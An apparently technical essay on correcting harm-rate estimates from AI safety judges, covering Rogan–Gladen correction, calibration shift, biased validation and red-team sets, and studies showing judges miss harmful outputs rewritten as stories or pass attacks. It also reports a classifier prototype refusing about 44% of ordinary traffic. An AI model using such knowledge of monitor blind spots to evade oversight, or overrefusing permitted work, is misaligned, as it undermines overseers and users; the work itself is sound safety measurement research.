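Here, a given text is as likely to be harmful in one dataset as in another, so the first factor is stable. The second factor can change. For example, the judge may flag two texts, and the one more likely to be harmful may be common in the validation set while the other is common in the traffic. The curve would be stable if each judge output corresponded to exactly one text, but a yes-or-no judge has only two outputs for an enormous number of possible conversations.

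In every dataset in the invented judge example, an item's severity level determines whether it is harmful, so the features fully determine the label. Even so, 90% of the judge's flags are right in the enriched set and only 40% on the traffic. Most flags in the enriched set fall on plainly harmful items, while most flags on the traffic fall on harmless ones.

Wu and Resnick think the intrinsic account fits some medical settings and the extrinsic account fits many social media settings, where the words in a message cause readers to see it as toxic. Harm labels for AI outputs also mostly look extrinsic, since a reviewer reads the output and applies a policy to it. One exception is a label for whether a user intended to hurt someone, because the intention existed before the words did. But for most AI judges, the causal argument for stable error rates does not apply, and the one for a stable calibration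 curve is incomplete.

### The cost of choosing wrongly

To see how much the choice matters, Wu and Resnick simulated base and target datasets of 20,000 items each. They held the error rates fixed in half of the simulations and the calibration curve fixed in the other half. Their classifiers give scores, so "stable error rates" here means that the score distribution for harmful items is the same in both datasets, as is the one for harmless items. The method for this case, a mixture model, estimates the harm rate by finding the mix of the two distributions that best reproduces the observed scores. With a yes-or-no judge, this amounts to the Rogan–Gladen correction.

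| What was truly stable | Classifier | True rate, base | True rate, target | Estimate assuming stable error rates | Estimate assuming a stable calibration curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | strong | 20.0% | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Error rates | weak | 20.0% | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | strong | 23.1% | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | weak | 31.2% | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

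Even the weak classifier gave a good estimate under the right assumption, but under the wrong one it either missed nearly all of a real tripling or turned a two-point rise into one of more than sixty points. The strong classifier's worst error was about seven points, so a better judge gives some protection against a wrong assumption as well as a narrower interval.

Wu and Resnick then estimated the weekly share of toxic comments on news stories on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube during 2022. Their classifier was Perspective API, a toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit, and crowdworkers labelled about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021 for calibration. Sampling error was small compared with the difference between assuming stable error rates and assuming a stable calibration curve, which was large enough to change the ranking of the platforms. Towards the end of 2022, Twitter/X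 was less toxic than Reddit under the first assumption and more toxic under the second.

Perspective API changed in May 2022 and began giving many comments much lower scores. Wu and Resnick fitted a separate curve for each version. Estimates that assumed a stable curve stayed fairly level across the change, while those that assumed stable error rates dropped sharply. The comments probably didn't become much less toxic that week, so Wu and Resnick take this as one reason to prefer assuming a stable curve for toxicity. The reason is fairly weak, because a method that damps every change, real or spurious, would also keep the estimates fairly level. Two weak classifiers would also both give estimates near the base rate, and so would agree even when both were wrong.

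An AI judge's calibration curve, which converts its score into a probability, can also fail when the mix of tasks changes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied curves fitted on one task and then used on another, across thirteen judges, eight domains and 1,176 transfers. The difference in accuracy between the two tasks, often used as a warning sign, was a poor guide to failure. Its correlation with failure was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and fell to 0.09 when a second model had generated the answers.

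### The case for stable error rates

The best argument for stable error rates is that a usable correction has to work even when the validation set and the traffic have different harm rates. Human labels are expensive, so developers collect them in advance, often on sets with a far higher share of harmful items than real traffic, and keep using them while the traffic changes. The two harm rates are therefore almost certain to differ.

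Lee and colleagues compare five estimators on this point. The table lists each one with harmful as the positive class and adds the estimates it would produce for the invented judge, again with a validation set that is half harmful. The fourth column shows the estimates if the judge had made errors at the same rates on the traffic as in validation, and the last column uses the judge's actual flag rate. The true harm rate is 3.0% in both columns.

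| Estimator | Calculation | What has to hold | If error rates had held | Actual traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Flag rate in the traffic | Flag rate equals harm rate | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Calibration-only | Harm rate in the validation set | Same harm rate in both | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Difference | Flag rate in the traffic, plus harm rate minus flag rate in the validation set | Same gap between true labels and judge labels in both | 6.3% | 6.9% |
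| Conditional calibration | Shares of harmful items among flagged and unflagged items, weighted by the flag rate | Stable calibration curve | 9.3% | 9.8% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Flag rate corrected for sensitivity and specificity | Stable error rates | 3.0% | 3.6% |

The difference estimator is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that combine many machine labels with a few human ones. Only the Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the truth when the harm rate is all that differs. It also comes closest on the actual traffic, where that condition doesn't hold, but this result depends on the numbers in this example.

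Lee and colleagues assume that the share of each true label can differ between the calibration and test data, but that the probability of each judge output given the true label stays the same. By Bayes' rule, a difference in the shares changes the calibration curve, which biases the conditional calibration estimator. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses only the quantities that stay the same. In their simulation, the judge graded answers as correct or incorrect. They held the share of correct answers at 0.5 in the test data and varied it from 0.25 to 0.75 in the calibration data. The Rogan–Gladen estimate was always unbiased, the naive estimate was always biased, and the other three were biased whenever the two shares differed.

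*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar result, although the result favors Rogan–Gladen over the paper's own method, which uses a calibration curve. About 51% of the labels in the test data were positive, and the experiment varied the share of positives in the calibration data from 30% to 70%. The average size of the Rogan–Gladen bias stayed below 0.007, while the calibration-curve method was off by −0.14 at one end of that range and +0.14 at the other.

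These tests confirm the algebra but provide little evidence for the premise that the judge's error rates stay the same across datasets. Lee and colleagues gave their simulated judge the same error rates in both datasets. In tests on real data, researchers usually change the balance of labels by drawing more or fewer items at random from each class, which leaves the case mix within each class unchanged. Wu and Resnick make this criticism of earlier work on estimating class shares, which built test sets by removing positives or negatives at random. That procedure preserves the error rates by construction, but real traffic does not arise that way.

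Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting’s On the Application of ROC Analysis*, argue that in some domains the classes change in size but not in character. When an infection spreads, more people have fever and cough, but barring a mutation the symptoms should occur in the same proportions among the infected. In a factory that coats fluorescent tubes, ageing heating elements produce more defective tubes, but the defects look the same as before. A test's true-positive and false-positive rates should then hold even as the number of cases changes.

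### What the same judge and prompt leave open

Lee and colleagues justify their premise by noting that developers commonly use the same judge and prompting strategy on both datasets. This means a given conversation has the same probability of being flagged in either dataset. But sensitivity is the average of those probabilities over the harmful conversations, and the mix of harmful conversations can still differ between datasets. If mild cases, which the judge is less likely to flag, make up a larger share of the harmful conversations in the traffic than in the validation set, sensitivity will be lower on the traffic even though the judge treats each conversation the same way.

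Lee and colleagues prove that the correction is unbiased if error rates are stable, however much the harm rate differs. The spectrum effect is consistent with this result, but it makes error rates unstable in many applications. The case mix can change without biasing the correction if the average probability of a flag stays the same within each class, but nothing about the judge or its prompt makes that likely.

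Lee and colleagues expect harm rates to differ because people construct calibration datasets to analyse how a judge makes errors, whereas test data reflect realistic use. A set built to study errors will probably also contain an unusual number of difficult items, or at least an unusual selection of them. The decisions that change its harm rate therefore tend to change its case mix too, which makes a correction less likely to carry over.

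They acknowledge in their limitations section that the premise may fail if "nuisance factors" such as response length, style or prompt type affect the judge differently across datasets, and they suggest estimating error rates separately for, say, short and long responses. Fiedler raises a related worry about reusing one set of error rates for several models. Severity is harder to deal with than length or style because it is part of what the judge is supposed to measure. Developers could in principle train a judge to ignore length, but a judge that ignored severity would be useless. A judge that responds to severity will usually make more mistakes near the line between harmless and harmful.

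Machine-learning researchers raised the same objection two decades ago without the medical vocabulary. In *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, Webb and Ting (2005) warned against expecting stable error rates when the features cause the class, or when a class contains causally relevant subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates. In their reply, Fawcett and Flach concede both points and add a complication from their own work on mobile phone fraud. Fraud produces its own features, as an infection does. But legitimate customers include businesses, teenagers and people who keep a phone only for emergencies, and fraudsters have their subgroups too. If one subgroup grows faster than the others, the error rates can change.

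After these concessions, the two sides disagree mainly about how often the problem occurs. Both of Webb and Ting's conditions usually apply to AI judges, because reviewers derive the label from the text and there are many kinds of harmful output.

### How large the error is

The size of the resulting error follows from the flag-rate equation. Write each error rate on the traffic as the validation value plus a change. The flag rate then splits into two parts:

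flag rate = [harm rate × validation sensitivity + (1 − harm rate) × (1 − validation specificity)] + [harm rate × change in sensitivity − (1 − harm rate) × change in specificity]

The first bracket is the flag rate that the judge would have produced with its validation error rates, and the correction turns it back into the true harm rate. The second bracket is left over. The correction divides it by J along with everything else, so:

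bias = [harm rate × change in sensitivity − (1 − harm rate) × change in specificity] / J

Each change is the traffic value minus the validation value, and J is the validation value. The formula is exact for changes of any size, but it doesn't include sampling error. Fiedler derives the same expression for error rates taken from another model's answers.

The invented judge's sensitivity falls by 0.233, from 0.95 to 0.717. Multiplying this change by the harm rate of 0.03 and dividing by 0.93 gives −0.75 percentage points. The judge's specificity falls by 0.013, from 0.98 to 0.967. Multiplying that change by 0.97 and dividing by 0.93 gives −1.35 points, which the formula subtracts, so the estimate rises by 1.35 points. Together, the two changes raise the estimated harm rate by 0.60 points, from 3.0% to 3.6%.

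Sensitivity fell by 23 points and specificity by little more than one, but the drop in specificity had nearly twice the effect on the estimate because it applies to the 97 harmless conversations in every 100, while the drop in sensitivity applies to the three harmful ones. At this harm rate, a one-point change in specificity moves the estimate about 32 times as far as a one-point change in sensitivity.

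The imbalance grows as harm becomes rarer. Suppose the harm rate is 0.05%, the share of messages that OpenAI estimated to show signs of suicidal thinking or intent, and the correction uses the invented judge's validation figures. If the judge lost half its sensitivity on the traffic, the estimate would fall by about half, and even a total loss would only reduce it to about zero. If its specificity fell from 98.0% to 97.9%, the estimate would roughly triple, and a slightly larger drop would multiply it many times over.

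A change in case mix can distort trends as well as single estimates. Suppose near-misses double from 7% to 14% of the invented judge's traffic, perhaps because a news story prompts people to ask about overdoses, while the harmful items stay the same. The corrected harm rate rises from 3.6% to 5.0%, although the true rate is still 3.0%. Developers comparing one month with the next could mistake this change in error for a change in harm, whereas a constant error would cancel out.

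The two terms can also cancel by chance. Fiedler notes that they partly offset each other when sensitivity and specificity change in the same direction. If near-misses made up 3.9% of the invented judge's traffic instead of 7%, the two terms would cancel completely and the corrected estimate would be 3.0%, the true rate. The judge would still miss 28% of harmful conversations, when its developers believed it missed 5%. One estimate that matches the true harm rate is therefore poor evidence that the error rates behind it are right, and a change in either class could undo the match.

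The relative weight of the two terms depends on how common the positive class is. In an example from Fiedler, a judge grades answers to mathematics questions, with correct answers counted as positive. Sensitivity and specificity are both six points lower than the borrowed figures. Because about 74% of the answers are correct, the sensitivity term has nearly three times the weight of the specificity term, and the net bias is −5.4 points. The actual estimate was 7.3 points too low, and Fiedler attributes the remaining 1.9 points to sampling noise.

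If sensitivity falls and specificity rises, both terms are negative, so they don't offset each other and the corrected harm rate is too low. The correlation Murad and colleagues found in medical studies suggests this will be common when developers apply error rates measured on a set with a lot of harm to traffic with very little.

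## How curated and red-team validation sets misstate a judge's error rates

Developers could avoid most of this problem by labelling a random sample of the target traffic, but few of its items would be harmful. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) tested a judge that looks for suicide risk and self-harm in conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Without seeing the judge's verdicts, clinicians labelled 600 conversations drawn at random from 20,000 real ones, and found suicide risk or self-harm in six. The judge flagged all six, but with so few cases the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%. It passed 589 of the other 594, a specificity of 99.2% (95% interval 98.1% to 99.7%). Four of the six authors work for the company that makes Ash, though the blind labelling offers some protection against bias.

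At the same rate, clinicians would have to read about 10,000 conversations to find 100 such cases. Most developers therefore collect harmful items elsewhere and choose harmless ones to go with them. Each choice can change the case mix, often in a predictable direction.

### How each selection step changes the error rates

People who write test prompts tend to make the harmful ones plainly harmful and the harmless ones plainly harmless. With few hard cases in either class, the measured sensitivity and specificity are both too high. Real users send harder cases that a test writer probably wouldn't think of. One user of the Ash chatbot, for example, invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and degrees of risk. The chatbot interpreted later messages written only in this code correctly, but the safety classifier that runs alongside it missed them.

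Dropping the items on which annotators disagree has a similar effect, because people disagree most about borderline cases. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), a comparison of safety judges, filters its data this way, using a panel of seven judges instead of human annotators. It keeps only the outputs that no judge flagged or that at least five did. The panel disagreed badly, and Cohen's kappa for one pair of judges was 0.033, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is an understandable reason to filter, but a judge will probably score better on the outputs that were kept than on those that were dropped.

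Dropping only some of the borderline items still distorts the estimates. Suppose the invented judge's developers label a random sample of traffic but drop half of the level-2 and level-3 items because of disagreements over their labels. Measured sensitivity is then 0.775 and specificity is 0.973, and the corrected harm rate is 3.6%, about as wrong as if they had dropped every borderline item. Settling disagreements is safer than dropping the items. When two psychologists disagreed about 11 of the flagged Ash conversations, a third decided, so the hard cases were kept.

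Balancing the classes, so that half of the items are harmful, does not distort the error rates as long as developers pick items at random within each class, but it does change measures that combine the two classes. The invented judge's precision is 40% on its traffic but would be 96% on a balanced sample of the same traffic. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, would rise from 0.51 to 0.82. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) uses F1 to compare versions of a guardrail that runs in production. That works for comparing versions on one test set, but an F1 score from a balanced set does not predict the score on traffic where harm is rare.

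Balancing a validation set can distort a judge's measured error rates when one class runs short and developers add cases from another source. The test sets for new threats in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* come from real traffic, but the defending team added benign cases where the traffic had too few. Such additions have their own mix of cases, so the measured error rate can be too low or too high, depending on whether they are easier or harder than the cases they stand in for.

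Developers add near-misses to validation sets because a judge that flagged every mention of hacking would pass a test whose only harmless items were recipes and holiday plans. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a famous data breach. If near-misses are more common in the validation set than in the traffic, measured specificity will be lower than the judge's specificity on that traffic.

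The effect of collections of successful attacks on measured sensitivity is harder to predict. If an attack succeeded by getting past a defence that resembles the judge, the judge will probably miss it too, and measured sensitivity will be too low. But the definition of success can also select for obvious cases. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an Anthropic study, counted an attack as successful on a question only if the answer earned at least half the score of a typical answer from a model without safety training. Such answers would be detailed and openly harmful, so a judge might detect them more easily than the vague, partial answers in ordinary traffic.

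Red-team collections can also contain mislabeled items when a judge decides which attacks succeeded. Some automated attacks make thousands of attempts at each request. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, then 10,000 harmless outputs will produce about ten false successes. Unless people check them, these enter the collection as harmful items, and any judge that makes the same mistakes will be scored as correct for flagging them.

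Developers often label only the items that some judge has already flagged. Epidemiologists call the resulting error verification bias. Labellers never see the harmful items that the first judge missed, or most of the easy harmless ones. A second judge that makes similar mistakes will therefore appear more sensitive and less specific than it is. If developers test a judge only on items it flagged itself, its measured sensitivity will be 100% and its measured specificity 0%, however accurate it is.

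Stamatis and colleagues also reviewed flagged conversations. In December 2025, the judge flagged 224 of 10,000 conversations. The safety classifier had already detected 156 of these, so clinicians reviewed only the other 68 and confirmed 35. From these numbers alone, the judge's precision could be anywhere from 16% to 85%, depending on how many of the 156 unreviewed flags were correct. By comparison, 6 of the judge's 11 flags in the random sample were correct.

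### The same judge on different sets

The table applies these steps to the invented judge, changing only the validation set from row to row. In every row, the judge flags 5.35% of the traffic, and 3.0% of the traffic is truly harmful. The last row assumes that a second judge screened the traffic beforehand, that both judges have the same probability of flagging an item at each severity level, and that their mistakes are independent within a level.

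| Validation set | Harmful items | Harmless items | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-cut cases only | level 4 | level 1 | 0.950 | 0.980 | 3.6% |
| Random traffic, half of levels 2 and 3 dropped | levels 3 and 4 | levels 1 and 2 | 0.775 | 0.973 | 3.6% |
| Random traffic, classes balanced | as in traffic | as in traffic | 0.717 | 0.967 | 3.0% |
| Hard attacks with plainly harmless items | level 3 | level 1 | 0.600 | 0.980 | 5.8% |
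| Plain harm with near-misses | level 4 | level 2 | 0.950 | 0.800 | −19.5% |
| Borderline cases only | level 3 | level 2 | 0.600 | 0.800 | −36.6% |
| Enriched set | levels 3 and 4 | levels 1 and 2 | 0.845 | 0.908 | −5.1% |
| Traffic that a second judge flagged | levels 3 and 4 | levels 1 and 2 | 0.755 | 0.901 | −6.9% |

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report such differences for real judges. They gave two Gemini models the same instructions for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks and ran both models on several test sets. The same principle applies even though these judges read users' requests and most of the judges discussed here read outputs.

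| Test set | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| *Harmless requests wrongly flagged* | | |
| Ordinary coding prompts | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Near-misses, single request | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Near-misses, longer conversation | 19.7% | 13.1% |
| *Attack requests missed* | | |
| Plain requests | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Longer conversations | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Automated red-teaming | 20.7% | 33.9% |

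Flash wrongly flagged near-misses 47 times as often as ordinary coding prompts. If near-misses made up 2% of harmless traffic and ordinary prompts the rest, near-misses would cause about half of Flash's false flags. Pro is better on near-misses and Flash on attacks, so a developer could make either judge look superior by changing the proportions of each. Kramár and colleagues suspect that some wrong labels contribute to the poor results, but wrong labels would have to be very common among the near-misses to explain the 47-fold gap.

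### Why a harder set does not make the estimate conservative

Red-team sets are often harder than real traffic, as the Gemini figures suggest, so they often overstate the judge's error rates. Estimates that use these overstated rates are not necessarily conservative, because they can make the monitored model look better than it is.

On the enriched set, the hypothetical judge flagged 9.2% of harmless items, but on the traffic it flagged only 5.35% of all items. The correction therefore subtracts more false flags than the judge raised in total, which makes the estimated rate of harm negative. If the developers then replaced the negative estimate with zero, as people often do with impossible values, they would report no harm in traffic that contains 3,000 harmful conversations per 100,000.

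The estimate can also be much too low without turning negative. It reaches zero when near-misses make up about 19% of the harmless validation items, compared with 7% of the harmless traffic. If near-misses make up 12% of those items and the harmful items match the traffic, the estimate would be 1.8%, which looks plausible but is only a little over half the true rate.

A harder set gives a conservative estimate when only the harmful items are harder. In the row with hard attacks and plainly harmless items, the developers believe that the judge misses 40% of harm when it actually misses 28%, and the estimate rises to 5.8%. But red-team sets often contain harder harmful and harmless items, and at low harm rates specificity affects the estimate far more than sensitivity does. Developers therefore need to know which class is harder, and by how much, before they call an estimate conservative.

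### Changing only the style of the output

Validation items can differ from traffic in style as well as severity. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) changed the style of outputs but kept their meaning. They took 100 human-labelled model responses, half harmful and half harmless, from a standard dataset for comparing judges, and had another language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, as formal news and as a story. Fresh human labels matched the originals for every list and story and for 99% of the news versions, so the rewriting hardly changed which responses people considered harmful.

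Four widely used open safety judges then labelled all the versions. Lists made little difference, but stories did.

| Judge | Harmful missed, original | Harmful missed, story | Harmless flagged, original | Harmless flagged, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

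With 50 items in each class, each item counts for two percentage points, so the smallest changes are not meaningful. The rise from 12% to 36% is 12 more misses out of 50 on the same underlying responses, which is too many to attribute to chance. The first three judges flagged fewer stories in both classes, as they would with higher thresholds, while LLaMA Guard flagged slightly more, so no single adjustment for story-like text would suit all four.

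Although the rise in misses is the main result, the fall in false flags can have a larger effect on a corrected harm rate. Suppose all traffic consists of stories, 3% of them harmful, and developers correct the HarmBench classifier's flag rate using the error rates measured on the original style. The extra misses lower the estimated harm rate by about 1 percentage point, and the drop in false flags lowers it by almost 12 more, giving an estimate of about −10%.

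No one in this experiment was trying to deceive the judges. Eiras and colleagues also showed that deliberate attacks can make some judges pass every harmful output, so error rates measured on ordinary text poorly predict how accurate the judges are under attack.

### An audit that found judges close to chance

The worst figures for judges come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (ICML 2026), which concludes that judges in adversarial safety tests do, on average, only slightly better than a coin flip. The study took 100 harmful requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench, a public collection, and put them to four open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. It used five methods, from simply asking to automated attacks, some of which use a judge's scores to choose or improve their attempts.

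The StrongREJECT judge scored every output, and people labelled only those it flagged. They used a scale from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counted as harmful. They were asked to judge whether the model complied, so an answer could count as harmful even if its instructions would not work. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and paid annotators to label the other 4,272. In a check of 90 assignments, the researchers agreed with 95% of the paid annotators' harmful-or-harmless decisions.

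They then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and the HarmBench classifier. For the main comparison, they drew a subset of 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful for each pair of model and attack. Guessing would therefore be right 50% of the time, and many of the judges' accuracies were close to that. The HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of the outputs that Llama-3.1-8B gave to direct requests, and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

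Moving the threshold did not help much. For JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. AUROC is the probability that a judge scores a random harmful output above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. Accuracy also varied with the model, the individual request and the category of harm. Outputs from smaller models were slightly harder to judge. Direct requests were among the hardest cases for one model and among the easier ones for another, so developers could not subtract a fixed amount from the judge's accuracy for each type of attack.

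Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives the number of labels as both 6,642 and 6,442, and the two batches add up to 6,642. It also describes 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642, so either the counts or the percentages are reversed. The paper also reports that each level of the scale has fewer outputs than the level before. If so, levels 3 to 5 can contain at most 60% of the outputs, which rules out 78%, so the percentages must be reversed. People therefore rejected nearly four-fifths of StrongREJECT's flags in this sample, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the sample as "relatively balanced".

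A larger problem with the headline result is that every harmless output in the audit is one that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged. According to the paper, the vast majority of attack attempts fail, usually producing refusals, heavily hedged answers or irrelevant text. Most of these outputs never reached the labellers. On the balanced subset, StrongREJECT would be right about every harmful output and wrong about every harmless one, so it would score exactly 50%. Any judge that always agreed with it would get the same score, even if both were highly accurate on the full range of outputs.

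The screening need not lower accuracy this much. In the last row of the table for the invented judge, the two judges' mistakes are independent within each severity level. The invented judge would still be right on 83% of a balanced set of the second judge's flags, compared with 84% of a balanced sample of all traffic. The audited judges' results near 50% suggest that they share many of StrongREJECT's mistakes. The paper's stress test supports this. At least three of the four judges were right on 30% or less of the outputs that all the others misjudged, although their overall accuracy was between 51% and 59%.

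A hypothetical calculation shows how far accuracy on the audit could be from accuracy on all outputs. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 50 of every 1,000 outputs and 39 of those are harmless, in line with the audit. Another judge clears half of the 39 and 99% of the other 950, which are all assumed to be harmless for simplicity. Its specificity is 50% on the audit and 97% on all outputs. Its sensitivity on all outputs would remain unknown, because the audit excludes any harmful outputs that StrongREJECT missed.

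Eiras and colleagues also tested two of these judges. On the original responses, the HarmBench classifier was right 83% of the time and LLaMA Guard 92%. Those responses were selected differently, so neither these figures nor the coin-flip result gives the judges' true accuracy, and using either to correct a count from deployment would be a mistake.

The audit is much better evidence about StrongREJECT's precision, because measuring precision requires a sample of flagged outputs. The paper multiplies each attack's reported success rate by the share of flags that people confirmed. In one comparison, an attack that relies on very many attempts had the highest reported success rate but the lowest corrected rate. The objection to the headline therefore doesn't undermine the finding that false flags account for part of some attacks' reported success. However, the correction assumes that every unflagged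 output is harmless, so it can only lower a success rate.

The paper's proposed remedy is a subset of 41 requests whose outputs the judges assessed most accurately. Restricting the test to these raises average accuracy to 70%, from a baseline reported as 57% in the text and 53% in a caption. Some of that gain is probably luck, because the study chose the requests by measured accuracy, and some will have scored well by chance. An easier set may be useful for comparing attacks, because it helps keep the judge's mistakes from determining which attack ranks first. But it is a poor basis for estimating harm in deployment because, like dropping disputed items, it removes hard cases.

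### Safety classifiers on benchmarks and in production

Few published studies measure one safety classifier's error rates on both a benchmark and labelled production traffic. Anthropic's work on Constitutional Classifiers comes fairly close. These classifiers block conversations that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An early prototype did well in a bug-bounty programme, where none of 113 reports contained adequately detailed answers to all ten target questions. But *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. Very little of that traffic can have been about weapons, so the prototype's specificity on it was probably around 56%. The bug-bounty results did not show this, because people trying to break a system send it few ordinary requests.

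Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that an improved version of that first system refused 0.38% of production traffic. They set the thresholds of two further systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. On Anthropic's production traffic, the two systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. If developers assumed that all the WildChat refusals were mistakes and used 0.1% as the false-positive rate, the corrected harm rate would be negative for both systems, because each refused less than 0.1% of production traffic.

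The gap between 0.1% and 0.038% is small, but it matters when the harm may be rarer than that. The two systems also had the same result on this measure in the benchmark but differed by almost a factor of two in production, so no single conversion factor would have worked for both. The evidence is limited because refusals include correct ones, and because the two systems guarded different Claude models in the red-team tests, so their production traffic may have differed as well.

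OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports published with its new models, show how a benchmark can shift towards hard cases. By the time of GPT-5, recent models were scoring almost perfectly on OpenAI's standard test for disallowed content, and the company introduced a harder set based on production data. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI explains that it built this set around cases where its existing models were not yet responding ideally, and warns that the models' error rates on it do not represent average production traffic. A grader's error rates measured on such a set would need the same warning.

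Williams and colleagues tested another set of this kind, made up of real prompts that had previously led OpenAI's models to misbehave. They looked at categories of disallowed content whose measured rate in production changed by at least half from one model to the next. The set predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Using the new model to replay a representative sample of earlier conversations predicted it 92% of the time. These results are about how often a grader judged that models misbehaved, and the comparison cannot separate a change in the models' behaviour from a difference in the grader's accuracy on the two kinds of prompt.

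## Using a judge on the outputs of a new model

A new model can change a judge's error rates even if the users, their requests and the judge stay the same, because the judge is assessing different outputs. If the flag rate then falls, the new model may be safer, or its harmful outputs may be harder for the judge to recognise.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a change of this kind. Earlier models mostly either helped with a request or refused it. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give "safe-completions", which help as far as OpenAI's safety policy allows, and found that its remaining safety failures were less severe than those of its predecessor, o3. Less severe failures are closer to the borderline, where judges tend to miss more. The harmless outputs may also become harder to judge, because a careful, general answer to a question about explosives looks more like a harmful output than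 a one-line refusal does.

More capable models can also make mistakes that are harder to spot. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained small judges to pick the correct one of two answers written by the same model. The older models solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style math problems, and the newer ones solved 42% to 50%. Every judge trained on the older models' answers to these problems was less accurate on the newer models' answers. Retraining on newer answers helped, so the difficulty of those answers does not fully explain the drop. Judges trained on newer answers also performed fairly well on older ones. Large judges that are prompted rather than specially trained may lose less accuracy as models improve.

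A judge's errors can also depend on the style of the model it is judging. In a coding test from *Causal Judge Evaluation*, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own programs by 6.5 points out of 100, even after calibration. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy varied with the model that wrote the outputs.

### A false improvement

Suppose the developers of the invented judge have now labelled enough random traffic to know its true sensitivity (0.717) and specificity (0.967) on their current model. With these values, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives the right harm rate, 3.0%. The developers then release a new model that is harmful just as often and has the same mix of harmless outputs, but all its harmful outputs are at level 3, where the judge flags 60%.

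Per 100,000 conversations, the judge now makes 1,800 correct flags instead of 2,150, along with the same 3,200 false ones. The flag rate falls from 5.35% to 5.0%. Correcting the new flag rate with the old error rates gives a harm rate of (0.050 + 0.967 − 1) / 0.684, or about 2.5%. The developers would report that harm had fallen by a sixth, when it had not fallen. With 100,000 conversations from each model, the drop in flags is more than three standard errors, so a significance test would support the false conclusion.

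The new model no longer produces plainly harmful outputs, but its harm rate is unchanged because it produces as many harmful outputs as before. If level 3 outputs are less dangerous, the new model is better, and developers should report this as a change in severity. However, the figures would be the same if the outputs were just as dangerous but better disguised.

Wordier refusals can have the opposite effect, because they produce more near-misses, which raise the corrected harm rate. If near-misses rose from 7% to just under 9% of traffic at the same time, the flag rate would return to 5.35%, and nothing would seem to have changed.

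Assuming a stable calibration curve instead gives 2.9% for the new model in the first example, which is closer to the truth. But this method also shrinks real changes. If harm had halved to 1.5% with the same case mix, the estimate would have been 2.6%.

### Differential misclassification

Epidemiologists call this problem differential misclassification. If doctors examine smokers more thoroughly than non-smokers, for example, they will miss fewer cases of lung disease among smokers, and smoking will look more harmful than it is.

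When error rates are the same in both groups, the flag-rate equation gives a simple result:

difference in flag rates = J × difference in harm rates

The raw comparison then understates the true difference but has the right sign, provided J is positive, and dividing it by J gives the true difference. When the error rates differ, the raw comparison can be too large, too small or in the wrong direction. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* cites papers on this problem by Bross in 1954, Copeland and colleagues in 1977 and Greenland in 1980. It expresses the error in the comparison using each group's signed error, which is the share of items that are false flags minus the share that are misses. The apparent difference between two groups equals the true difference plus the difference in signed error. For the invented judge, the signed error is 2.35 percentage points on the old model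 and 2.0 on the new one. This difference accounts for the whole 0.35-point fall in the flag rate.

The study compares prompts, but the same algebra applies to models. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, under six kinds of prompt. An automatic scorer, which passed ambiguous cases to a language model, flagged answers that made unsupported claims. The scorer's F1 score was 0.916 on 288 audited answers, but its false-positive rate was 2.6% (1 of 38) under one prompt and 33.3% (7 of 21) under another. The study could not rule out chance as the reason for this difference.

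Stronger evidence comes from 300 matched cases, in which the same model answered the same question under different prompts. In the scorer's labels, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral prompt. In the reference labels, the rise was only 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The scorer's estimate was 7.0 points higher than the reference estimate (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). In two other comparisons, the effect had the same direction in both sets of labels. The reference labels came from another language model, so the study shows that two automatic raters disagreed in a way that depended on the prompt, but not which was right.

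### Borrowed error rates in Fiedler's study

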